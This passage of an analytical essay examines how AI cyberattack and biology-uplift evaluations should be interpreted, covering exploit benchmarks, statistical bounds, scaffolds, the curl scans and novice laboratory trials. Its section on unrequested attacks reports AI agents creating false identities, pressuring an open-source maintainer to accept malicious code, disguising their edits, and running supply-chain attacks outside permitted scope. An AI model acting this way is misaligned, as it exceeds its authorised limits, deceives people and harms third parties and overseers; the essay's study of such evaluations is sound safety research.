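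The target's owner has the most control over the last premise. Once the owner installs a fix, a stronger model that repeats the weaker model's attack will fail and must find another way in. Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect by switching standard defences back on and repeating the successful attacks. None of the four weakest models' 38 successful attacks worked again, compared with 3 of 54 for GPT-5.4, 21 of 120 for GPT-5.5 and 45 of 157 for Mythos Preview. So a weak model's success against an undefended target supports a prediction about stronger models only for targets that are equally undefended.

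However, many real targets do stay open to attack. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and software vulnerabilities, cites Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. The premise therefore holds for many networks, though not for well-maintained ones.

### Why failures expire

A verified success stays true because the tested version of the model doesn't change. Anyone who keeps that version and rebuilds the set-up can expect the attack to work again on the same target at some rate. But better elicitation can overturn a failure without any change to the model, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2. People also tend to shorten "every model we tested failed" to "AI can't do this", which becomes false as soon as a new model succeeds.

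In February 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* reported that GPT-4 had hacked 73 percent of a set of test websites, while GPT-3.5 had hacked 7 percent and open-source models had hacked none. The paper concluded that "all existing open-source models are incapable of autonomous hacks".

In April the same group turned to real software in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They collected 15 publicly known flaws that a system's owner might not yet have fixed. They wrote an agent in 91 lines of code, gave it a browser, a terminal and web search, and ran it with ten models. When given the public description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 with GPT-4 and none with GPT-3.5 or any of the eight open-source models.

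The 87 percent is the share of flaws that GPT-4 exploited in at least one of five tries. It succeeded in 40 percent of individual runs. Without the description, it identified the right flaw in 5 cases but exploited only 1 of the 15. Fang and colleagues also report success on 82 percent of the 11 flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, which matches their list, since both of GPT-4's failures are in that group. They say that GPT-4 identified 55.6 percent of these later flaws without the description, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage (5 out of 9 does).

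Security specialists questioned what the 87 percent figure showed. Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Gregory (2024) that it might be an overstatement. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long, and noted that the agent could look them up on the web. He thought GPT-4 was combining existing pieces and had not shown that it could work out an attack. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain. He could not check further because Fang and colleagues had not published their code or the model's outputs and offered the prompts only on request.

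Rohlf's objection narrows what we can conclude from GPT-4's success, but a real attacker can search the web too, so the study still shows that GPT-4 could attack known flaws, most of which had public exploits. The objection also doesn't explain why the other nine models scored zero, since they ran in the same agent with the same search tool and could have copied the same exploits. Fang and colleagues thought these models were much worse at using tools. If that was the reason, the zeros were weak evidence about the models' knowledge of security, and general improvements in tool use could have raised their scores.

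Open-weight models no longer score zero. According to Lbath and colleagues, Google's Chrome team confirmed vulnerabilities in April 2026 that an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had reported. They also cite an Anthropic comparison on browser-engine flaws, in which GLM-5.3 developed complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.1 exploited 4 vulnerabilities in May 2026, and three months later Z.ai claimed 130 for GLM-5.3. Z.ai allowed six hours per task, compared with two for Wang and colleagues, but the extra time probably explains little of the rise, since Opus 4.6 made nearly all of its progress in the first half hour of a six-hour run.

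Newer work also answers Rohlf's objection. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes two agents that used a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a JavaScript engine, to gain control over the program's memory, with no public exploit to copy. In ExploitGym, an automated judge reads the record of each apparent success and rejects those that merely reproduce a public exploit.

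Progress at finding flaws is harder to express as a single comparison with 2024. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6 percent of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed, and that 94.5 percent of an open-weight DeepSeek model's findings in one large codebase were correct. These are shares of reported flaws that were real, while GPT-4's 1 in 15 was the share of existing flaws that it managed to exploit, so the figures can't be compared directly. The later figures do show that open-weight models now find real vulnerabilities without human help.

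Models still fail on some old and well-known flaws. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports high success rates on some common types of flaw, but nearly every model failed on two known flaws, even with detailed guidance. These tests date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and a failure on an old flaw can become outdated as models improve, just like any other failure.

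Some recorded failures would count as successes for an attacker. ExploitGym gives credit only for exploiting the assigned flaw, which keeps the scores comparable. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 targets but received credit for only 120, because it got into the other 90 by an unintended path, often through a more useful flaw it had noticed nearby. Mythos Preview broke into 226 and received credit for 157. Someone using ExploitGym to judge misuse risk should look at the number of break-ins as well as the official score.

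### What ten runs can show

A model that fails in every run may still have a true success rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten runs of an attack, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26 percent. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A score of 0 out of 10 is therefore compatible with an attack that nearly always works for someone who keeps retrying.

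Ruling out a low success rate takes many more runs. To show with the same confidence that a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, testers would need 299 runs without a success. Those runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range. By the same calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent.

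Results between the extremes are just as imprecise. The table gives exact 95 percent intervals, one-sided for 0 out of 10 and two-sided for the others.

| Successes in 10 runs | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 26% |
| 1 | 0.3 to 45% |
| 3 | 7 to 65% |
| 6 | 26 to 88% |

The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had 3 and 6 successes on The Last Ones. Their intervals overlap from 26 to 65 percent, but overlap alone is a crude test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about a 37 percent chance that two models with the same true rate would differ by at least this much. Even 0 out of 10 against 3 out of 10 would not be convincing evidence of a difference, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 21 percent of the time. Showing that one model is better than another at an attack therefore requires more runs, or consistent results across several different tasks.

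One verified success in ten attempts leaves the success rate very uncertain, but it shows that the rate is above zero, however many later attempts fail.

All of these intervals cover only chance variation between repeated runs with the same model, set-up and target. They don't allow for a better scaffold, and more runs on one network don't show how the model would do on another. Predicting that requires a sample of targets. GPT-4's 13 successes out of 15 would give an interval of 60 to 98 percent if the 15 flaws were a random sample, but they were not. Fang and colleagues kept only flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce, and Rohlf sees this ease of reproduction as a central reason the results are misleading.

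### Whether evaluations can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart accept that a success sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but they deny that any failure sets an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. A model can also learn from material it reads during a task. One that is partly competent at each step of an attack might learn what it lacks along the way, and testers can't easily predict whether it will.

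Barnett and Thiergart are equally doubtful about forecasts. Developers look for precursor capabilities, milder skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to take precautions when they find them. This gives no warning if the dangerous skill appears before the next test or at the same time as its precursor. The studies of 2024 offer some support for this concern. GPT-3.5 scored zero on the 15 known flaws, so a developer who had tested only that model would have had no sign of what GPT-4 could do. The developer would have seen a faint sign on the easier website test, where GPT-3.5 hacked 7 percent of the sites and GPT-4 hacked 73 percent. The step was large again in 2026, when Opus 4.6 exploited 15 vulnerabilities on ExploitGym and Mythos Preview, announced about two months later, exploited 157.

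The reply is that an upper bound on misuse only has to cover a particular kind of attacker, as in Clymer's human-bounding elicitation. The developer then adds a safety margin, for example by requiring the model to fail at tasks well below the dangerous level.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluations could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers can gain that advantage by working with versions that have no safety training and fine-tuning them for the dangerous task, while the public has only monitored access. But Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important capabilities or routes to harm.

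The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone puts enough work into elicitation and how large the margin should be. Even a tenfold margin would have been too small in CyberSecEval 2. Meta would have multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's 5 percent to predict at most 50 percent, but the model reached 100. However, Meta had put little effort into elicitation, and the reply was that a margin should be added only after a large effort, so this case doesn't show that a more careful bound must fail.

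Even a careful bound rests on assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. It lists three for an existing model: the testers have considered every relevant route to harm, the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and the elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three for misuse.

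A model's failure on a test task is reassuring only if nobody could cause the harm without being able to do that task, an assumption that is easy to overlook. That assumption did not hold in GPT-5.5's 90 unintended break-ins, where the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw but took control of the target anyway. A developer who had to write the assumption down would at least have a reason to check for other ways to cause the harm.

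Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions for future models, including that the precursor skills are necessary for the dangerous ones and that a large enough gap separates the two. They say nobody can rigorously justify these assumptions at present. They also suggest that regulators could stop the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions very probably hold. Regulators who acted on both positions would halt any high-risk project whose case for safety depends on forecasting from evaluations, which is far more drastic than requiring disclosure of the assumptions. A regulator could require disclosure without the halt, and readers of a demonstration would still learn what its authors assumed.

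## Working out how a more capable model would change the attack

If an attacker can get access to a stronger model and the target stays the same, the model can usually repeat a weaker model's attack. It might also complete more steps without help, succeed more often, require less skill from the person directing it, or use a method that no earlier model had used. Each attempt might also cost less, so that an attacker can run many in parallel. A test of the weaker model gives evidence about some of these changes but not others.

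Changes in reliability and cost are the easiest to anticipate. Repeated runs with the weaker model give a starting success rate, and knowing which steps failed helps estimate how quickly that rate could rise. The weaker model's cost is a rough upper limit, because an attacker can keep using that model if the stronger one costs more. GPT-6 Astra's median cost on AISI's Zero Energy range was $429, so attacking a hundred similar networks would cost about $43,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median, the same attacks would cost about $17,000, and that model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget.

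It is harder to predict how much further a stronger model would get, because the steps after the weaker model's stopping point remain untested.

A test run by experts shows almost nothing about the skill an ordinary user would need, because the experts supply that skill themselves. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Evidence from elsewhere hints that less skill is now needed. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, receives hundreds of reports of security flaws. Producing a working demonstration of a flaw was once a complicated part of reporting it, but Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that "now it's just a prompt or two".

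A weaker model's runs are least informative about the new methods a more capable model might use. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Given only an objective, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Help Net Security, AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. Someone who had studied only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have had little reason to expect it.

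### How small gains per step add up

Suppose that an attack has n steps, that all of them must succeed, and that the model completes each one with probability p regardless of how the others went. Its chance of completing the whole attack is

P = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 37% |
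| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The middle column applies to an attack with as many steps as The Last Ones. Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 99 percent makes the whole attack about twenty times as likely to succeed, and the effect is larger for longer attacks.

One checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and the other in 6 of 10. If those were their true rates, the formula would give per-step success rates of about 96.3 percent for the first and 98.4 percent for the second. A benchmark of single steps would need roughly 900 tasks per model to detect that difference reliably. Two models can therefore score almost the same on short tasks even though one is twice as likely to complete a long attack.

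The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that failures are random. AISI's averages suggest that this is wrong for The Last Ones. If each step had a 96.3 percent chance of success and each run ended at its first failure, the average run would complete about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview's earlier checkpoint averaged 22. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which under the formula would mean that about 22 percent of its runs reached the end. None of its ten runs did, which would happen by chance only about 9 percent of the time. Ten runs are too few for either gap to be conclusive, but both are what we would expect if the models passed the early steps easily and then got stuck at a few hard ones.

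Now suppose that a model completes 31 of the steps 99.5 percent of the time and the remaining one only 35 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is again 30 percent. Perfecting the 31 easy steps would raise that rate only to 35 percent, but doubling the success rate on the hard step would raise it to 60. A rise from 30 to 60 percent could therefore mean that a model has become slightly better at every step or much better at one. Researchers can tell which by reading the records of the runs, but not from the overall success rates alone.

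If runs fail because of small random errors, success rises smoothly as models improve, and one can extrapolate from a weaker model. But the success rate can stay at zero through several releases and then jump if a single step blocks every run. Zero Energy may be an example, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs.

The assumption of independence also fails when a model notices its mistakes. A model that completes each step 80 percent of the time would almost never finish 32 steps. If it could recognise each failure and try the step up to three times, with the tries independent, it would complete each step 99.2 percent of the time and all 32 steps 77 percent of the time. The ability to recover can matter more than skill at any one step. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from Irregular, tests this ability directly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6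 Astra* describes attacks of several stages in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from intermediate failures. In the results Epoch AI collected, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7 percent.

Retrying a step or repeating the whole attack does not help if the model lacks the necessary idea. At a 30 percent success rate, five attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, but this assumes the model has that rate on every network. If it always succeeds on 30 percent of networks and never on the rest, five attempts are no better than one. The average success rate over many networks is the same in both cases, so testers need to repeat the attack on each network to distinguish them.

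### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it, for example by using it to run their own code. Models have not improved equally at both. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and that lead comes mostly from benchmarks of exploit writing. Anthropic's own analyses agree with those benchmarks. Earlier models could rarely write an exploit that ran arbitrary code, while Mythos Preview often could, even with minimal information about the flaw.

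By September 2026, the top score on one of these benchmarks, ExploitBench, had reached the maximum possible. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 and awards up to 16 points for each, depending on how much control the model gains. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score.

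The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark that measures only this skill. The closest is a private Anthropic test in which a model must find a flaw and then exploit it, and the lowest level of success is a crash. Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5 percent of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7 percent and Mythos 5 80 percent.

Companies that used Mythos Preview to check their own software praised it. Mozilla rated it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that recent models in general, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch cautions that these companies weren't neutral because they had free credits from Anthropic, and the extra spending may account for some of their findings.

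Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Better exploit writing can make the search for flaws less work even if the model is no better at spotting them, because a model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. An attacker with a hundred suspected flaws would no longer need an expert to go through them.

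### The curl case

Curl is a hard test because its developers had already searched it thoroughly for bugs. It has an estimated 20 to 30 billion installations, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before Mythos Preview scanned it. Stenberg never used the model himself. He explains in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that someone with access ran the scan and sent him the results on 6 May.

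The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers and one was a bug with no security consequences, though Epoch counts all four as false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools, and he attributed the excitement mainly to marketing. He also noted that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

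Many vulnerabilities remained in curl after the Mythos Preview scan, though Epoch may be right to infer that earlier tools had already found everything the model could otherwise have found. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, which developers found in a community effort after the scan. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced 22 more for the October release, including one of high severity, a rating that curl had given only twice since 2021. By November the total for the year had reached 81.

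So the scan almost certainly missed many flaws already in the code. Either Mythos Preview could not find them, or a single scan with an unknown budget and unknown prompts did not make full use of its abilities. Stenberg does not name the models behind the later discoveries, though he says that AI had some part in every recent report. The curl case is therefore poor evidence for or against a large improvement in the model's ability to find flaws.

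A later scan raises doubts about the claim that strong models judge severity well. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl's developers 45 claimed vulnerabilities. They confirmed 5 and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one report had the problem backwards and proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described. The service found 41 real faults but was poor at judging which of them mattered for security. We can't compare this result directly with the one from May, because Stenberg doubts that Anthropic says which model the service uses, and curl had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

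Low-severity flaws may also matter more as models improve. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview combined several minor flaws into a serious exploit. OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra found multiple flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user account to full control. Defenders who leave minor flaws unfixed because each is harmless alone are relying on attackers being unable to combine them.

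The startup AISLE, by contrast, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Epoch repeats the claim without describing how AISLE ran the test. If AISLE gave the models the short passage containing each flaw, it had already done most of the searching, because the difficulty in a real codebase is knowing which of 178,000 lines to suspect. The test would also need harmless passages, or corrected versions of the same code, since a model that calls everything vulnerable would recognise every flaw. Without those controls, the claim shows that small models may help someone who already knows where to look.

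Irregular's FrontierCyber tests require a model to find and exploit flaws in current commercial software and hardware, none of them planted for the test. Irregular found that success on easy tasks rose 4.5-fold, from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra, but success on medium tasks only doubled, from 15 to 30 percent. Predictions of what a stronger model would do in a particular attack should use results from tasks that resemble the attack in kind and difficulty.

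### The model or the system around it

Some practitioners think the choice of model matters less than the system built around it. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly hackathons in which teams used recent models to search public government code for flaws. The UK Government's account, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding. One team passed each codebase through six model stages that checked and challenged one another's results, and then a person verified every line. The centre concluded that "architecture matters the most" and that, with the right design, many leading and near-leading models perform comparably at scanning code.

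The hackathons were not designed to test that conclusion. The teams built different tools, searched different code and relied on human experts, and the centre does not report comparing different models in the same tool. Some of the 407 findings were weaknesses the organisations already knew about and had mitigated. Still, the conclusion is plausible for scanning code, since Epoch also thinks earlier models were already good at finding flaws. It does not extend to long attacks, because GPT-6 Astra consistently succeeded on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol had consistently failed.

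To separate the two effects, testers would need to run several models in each of several scaffolds, on the same tasks and with the same budget. Glazunov and Brand ran a small experiment of this kind on CyberSecEval 2 in 2024. The table gives the scores of two models with up to twenty attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Meta's procedure | Naptime scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
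| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With Meta's procedure, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.01 higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and switching GPT-3.5 Turbo to the Naptime scaffold added only 0.02. Either result alone would have suggested that the component being changed hardly matters. Changing both added 0.81, of which 0.78 appears only when the better model and the better scaffold are combined. Statisticians call this an interaction, and when it is large, there is no general answer to whether the model or the scaffold matters more.

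Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with 2026 models. Testing three models in three scaffolds, with ten runs of each combination, would take 90 runs. That would cost about $15,000 per range at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, which is not expensive by the field's standards. The testers should include scaffolds tuned for different models, since one tuned for the strongest model might limit the others' performance.

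Whether the scaffold or the model accounts for most of the difference would affect policy on misuse. If it is the scaffold, a good one published online makes everyone with an older model more capable, and restricting the newest model achieves little. If it is the model, restrictions delay misuse for longer. If the two interact strongly, as they did in 2024, public scaffolds might do little for today's open-weight models and then suddenly become useful when a better one appears, so attackers would gain more from that release than from any earlier one.

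### Attacks that nobody asked for

In July 2026, AISI carried out 122 test runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. It gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools, and tested them with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

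In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this extensive and severe.

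The agents were trying to solve the range. OpenAI notes AISI had named the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but had not explained how the agents could use the internet. A faulty prompt in some runs also led agents to believe no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

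Nine runs in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The comparison with the other models has the same problem, although it suggests that the behaviour was more common in a very capable model.

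AISI then built a simulation to test safely whether OpenAI's models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that the target relies on instead of attacking the target directly. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the simulation had no internet connection and that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes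 took that as approval.

OpenAI reached a seemingly opposite result in its own alignment tests, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be correct. OpenAI's statement covers a range of situations, while AISI chose one that resembled a known incident. AISI also counted completed attacks, and completing one takes ability as well as inclination:

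P(completes attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 10 percent of runs and succeeded in 63 percent of those, while Astra tried in 45 percent and succeeded in 65 percent. These invented figures would reproduce AISI's results almost exactly, and the two models would be about equally useful to someone who ordered the attack. If instead both models had tried equally often, the same results would mean that Astra was more than four times as useful. The completion rates alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

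Astra succeeded in 29.2 percent of runs, so its success rate in the runs where it tried must be at least that high. A person who ordered the same attack, with the classifiers off, could presumably expect at least that success rate under the same conditions. But the developers Astra deceived were part of the simulation. In July a real maintainer turned down the malicious code, though AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. AISI also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

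The incident and the simulations show that someone who gives an agent only a goal could end up with a supply-chain attack that they would not have known how to plan. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to avoid an agent that contacts strangers and posts in public on its own initiative. AISI discovered the July incident because an agent's network traffic set off an alert. Neither the incident nor the simulations show how often people will attempt such attacks, or whether the public versions of these models would help them.

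Scope restrictions also make tests differ from misuse. AISI's agents had a list of permitted targets, and an agent that respected the list had to give up any route through outside software or real people. A criminal would have no reason to impose such a list. A range that contains only the target network can therefore understate what a capable model would do for an attacker, unless the testers also simulate the people and outside software an attack could pass through.

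## Measuring what the model adds to a human attacker

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. As METR (2026) points out, this left it unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. In a benchmark, the model is graded on its answers to well-phrased questions. Novices have to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and do the laboratory work themselves, so the model's score doesn't measure how much better they would do with its help.

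Some of the model's ability goes to waste even when the whole task is on paper. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Novices who could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models often scored higher still when they worked alone. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second ratio, alongside the uplift ratio U, that captures this:

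S = (performance of people with AI) / (the better of people alone and AI alone)

In Zhang and colleagues' study, U was about 4 while S was often below 1. The models helped the novices a great deal, but novices using the models often did worse than the models alone. The sample was small. Ten participants without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice problems, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks.

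In a laboratory, the benefit of using a model can be lost in more ways. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that models often gave wrong answers on one task. Novices with models asked for materials sooner than novices without models, but both groups asked for the right materials at about the same rate. Both groups also rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows manual technique better than text does.

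### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial estimates what the same kind of people would have achieved without the model. Researchers recruit participants who resemble the attacker of interest and randomly assign them to two groups, so that talent and experience even out on average. Both groups get the same task, time and ordinary tools, and one also gets the model. The researchers register their main outcome measure before the trial so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. Graders don't know which group produced the work. Participants know whether they have the model, because there is no placebo for it, and those who expect it to help may try harder.

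The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose that 10 percent of people complete a task with the internet alone, 20 percent with existing models and 24 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is a factor of 2.4 over the internet alone but only 1.2 over existing models. CSIS argues for asking what a model adds to the tools an actor already has, which favours the second figure for release decisions. But a developer who looks only at that figure can miss a large cumulative change, since five releases that each multiply the success rate by 1.2 together multiply it by about 2.5.

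Few trials report both a model's uplift over the internet alone and its uplift over an older model, but the second can sometimes be calculated. According to Vaccaro and colleagues' review, Anthropic tested three of its models in 2025 on drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon. The ratio to the internet-only group was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.5 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives Opus 4 an uplift of about 1.7 over Sonnet 3.7.

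The internet-only group is also becoming more artificial, because an attacker searching the web today gets some AI help without looking for it. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines, and Zhang and colleagues had participants switch to a plain search page.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024

Two early trials found little or no uplift. RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two unnamed models. Experts scored how viable the plans were. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues gives a ratio of 0.94 for teams with a model relative to teams without one, meaning that teams with a model did slightly worse, though chance could easily explain the difference.

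OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students research tasks related to creating a biological threat. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse requests. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

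These results are weak evidence about whether a moderate effect existed, because RAND had only four to six teams in each condition and OpenAI had 25 people. Refusals may also have held RAND's teams back. Both studies graded written work, so they could not show what anyone would manage in a laboratory, and both used models that are now several generations old. There is less equivalent evidence for cyber attacks. The review lists one trial, in which 62 volunteers from Meta attempted a cybersecurity challenge, and Meta found no significant effect.

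### The novice laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial so far of AI help with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

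The participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together simulate how a laboratory recreates a virus. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group.

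The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. The table gives the results for each task. Hong and colleagues report some of these as ratios and differences, from which the counts can be calculated.

| Task | Internet only (76) | With models (77) | Ratio |
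|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 | 63 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 5 | 8 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was cell culture (P = 0.059), where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (P = 0.025). That result is weaker evidence than the P value suggests, because it excludes people who dropped out and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons.

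Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of any benefit. Combining the tasks makes better use of the data, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered outcome. The 1.4 figure also can't be multiplied by itself for each task in the sequence, since the same model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32.

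The model group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. Given more than eight weeks, an attacker might turn that extra progress into completed tasks, but the trial didn't run long enough to test this.

The result doesn't mean that 5 or 6 percent of novices could produce a virus on their own. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and had participants do the tasks separately instead of carrying a project through from start to finish.

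### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The main result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a large increase. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of success rates on the three core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6 percent, access to models could have lowered it to about 1.6 percent or raised it to about 17 percent.

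Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test with a 5 percent threshold. With five successes in the internet group, the model group needed 13 for a significant result. Twelve would have been 2.4 times the internet group's rate, but the difference would not have been significant.

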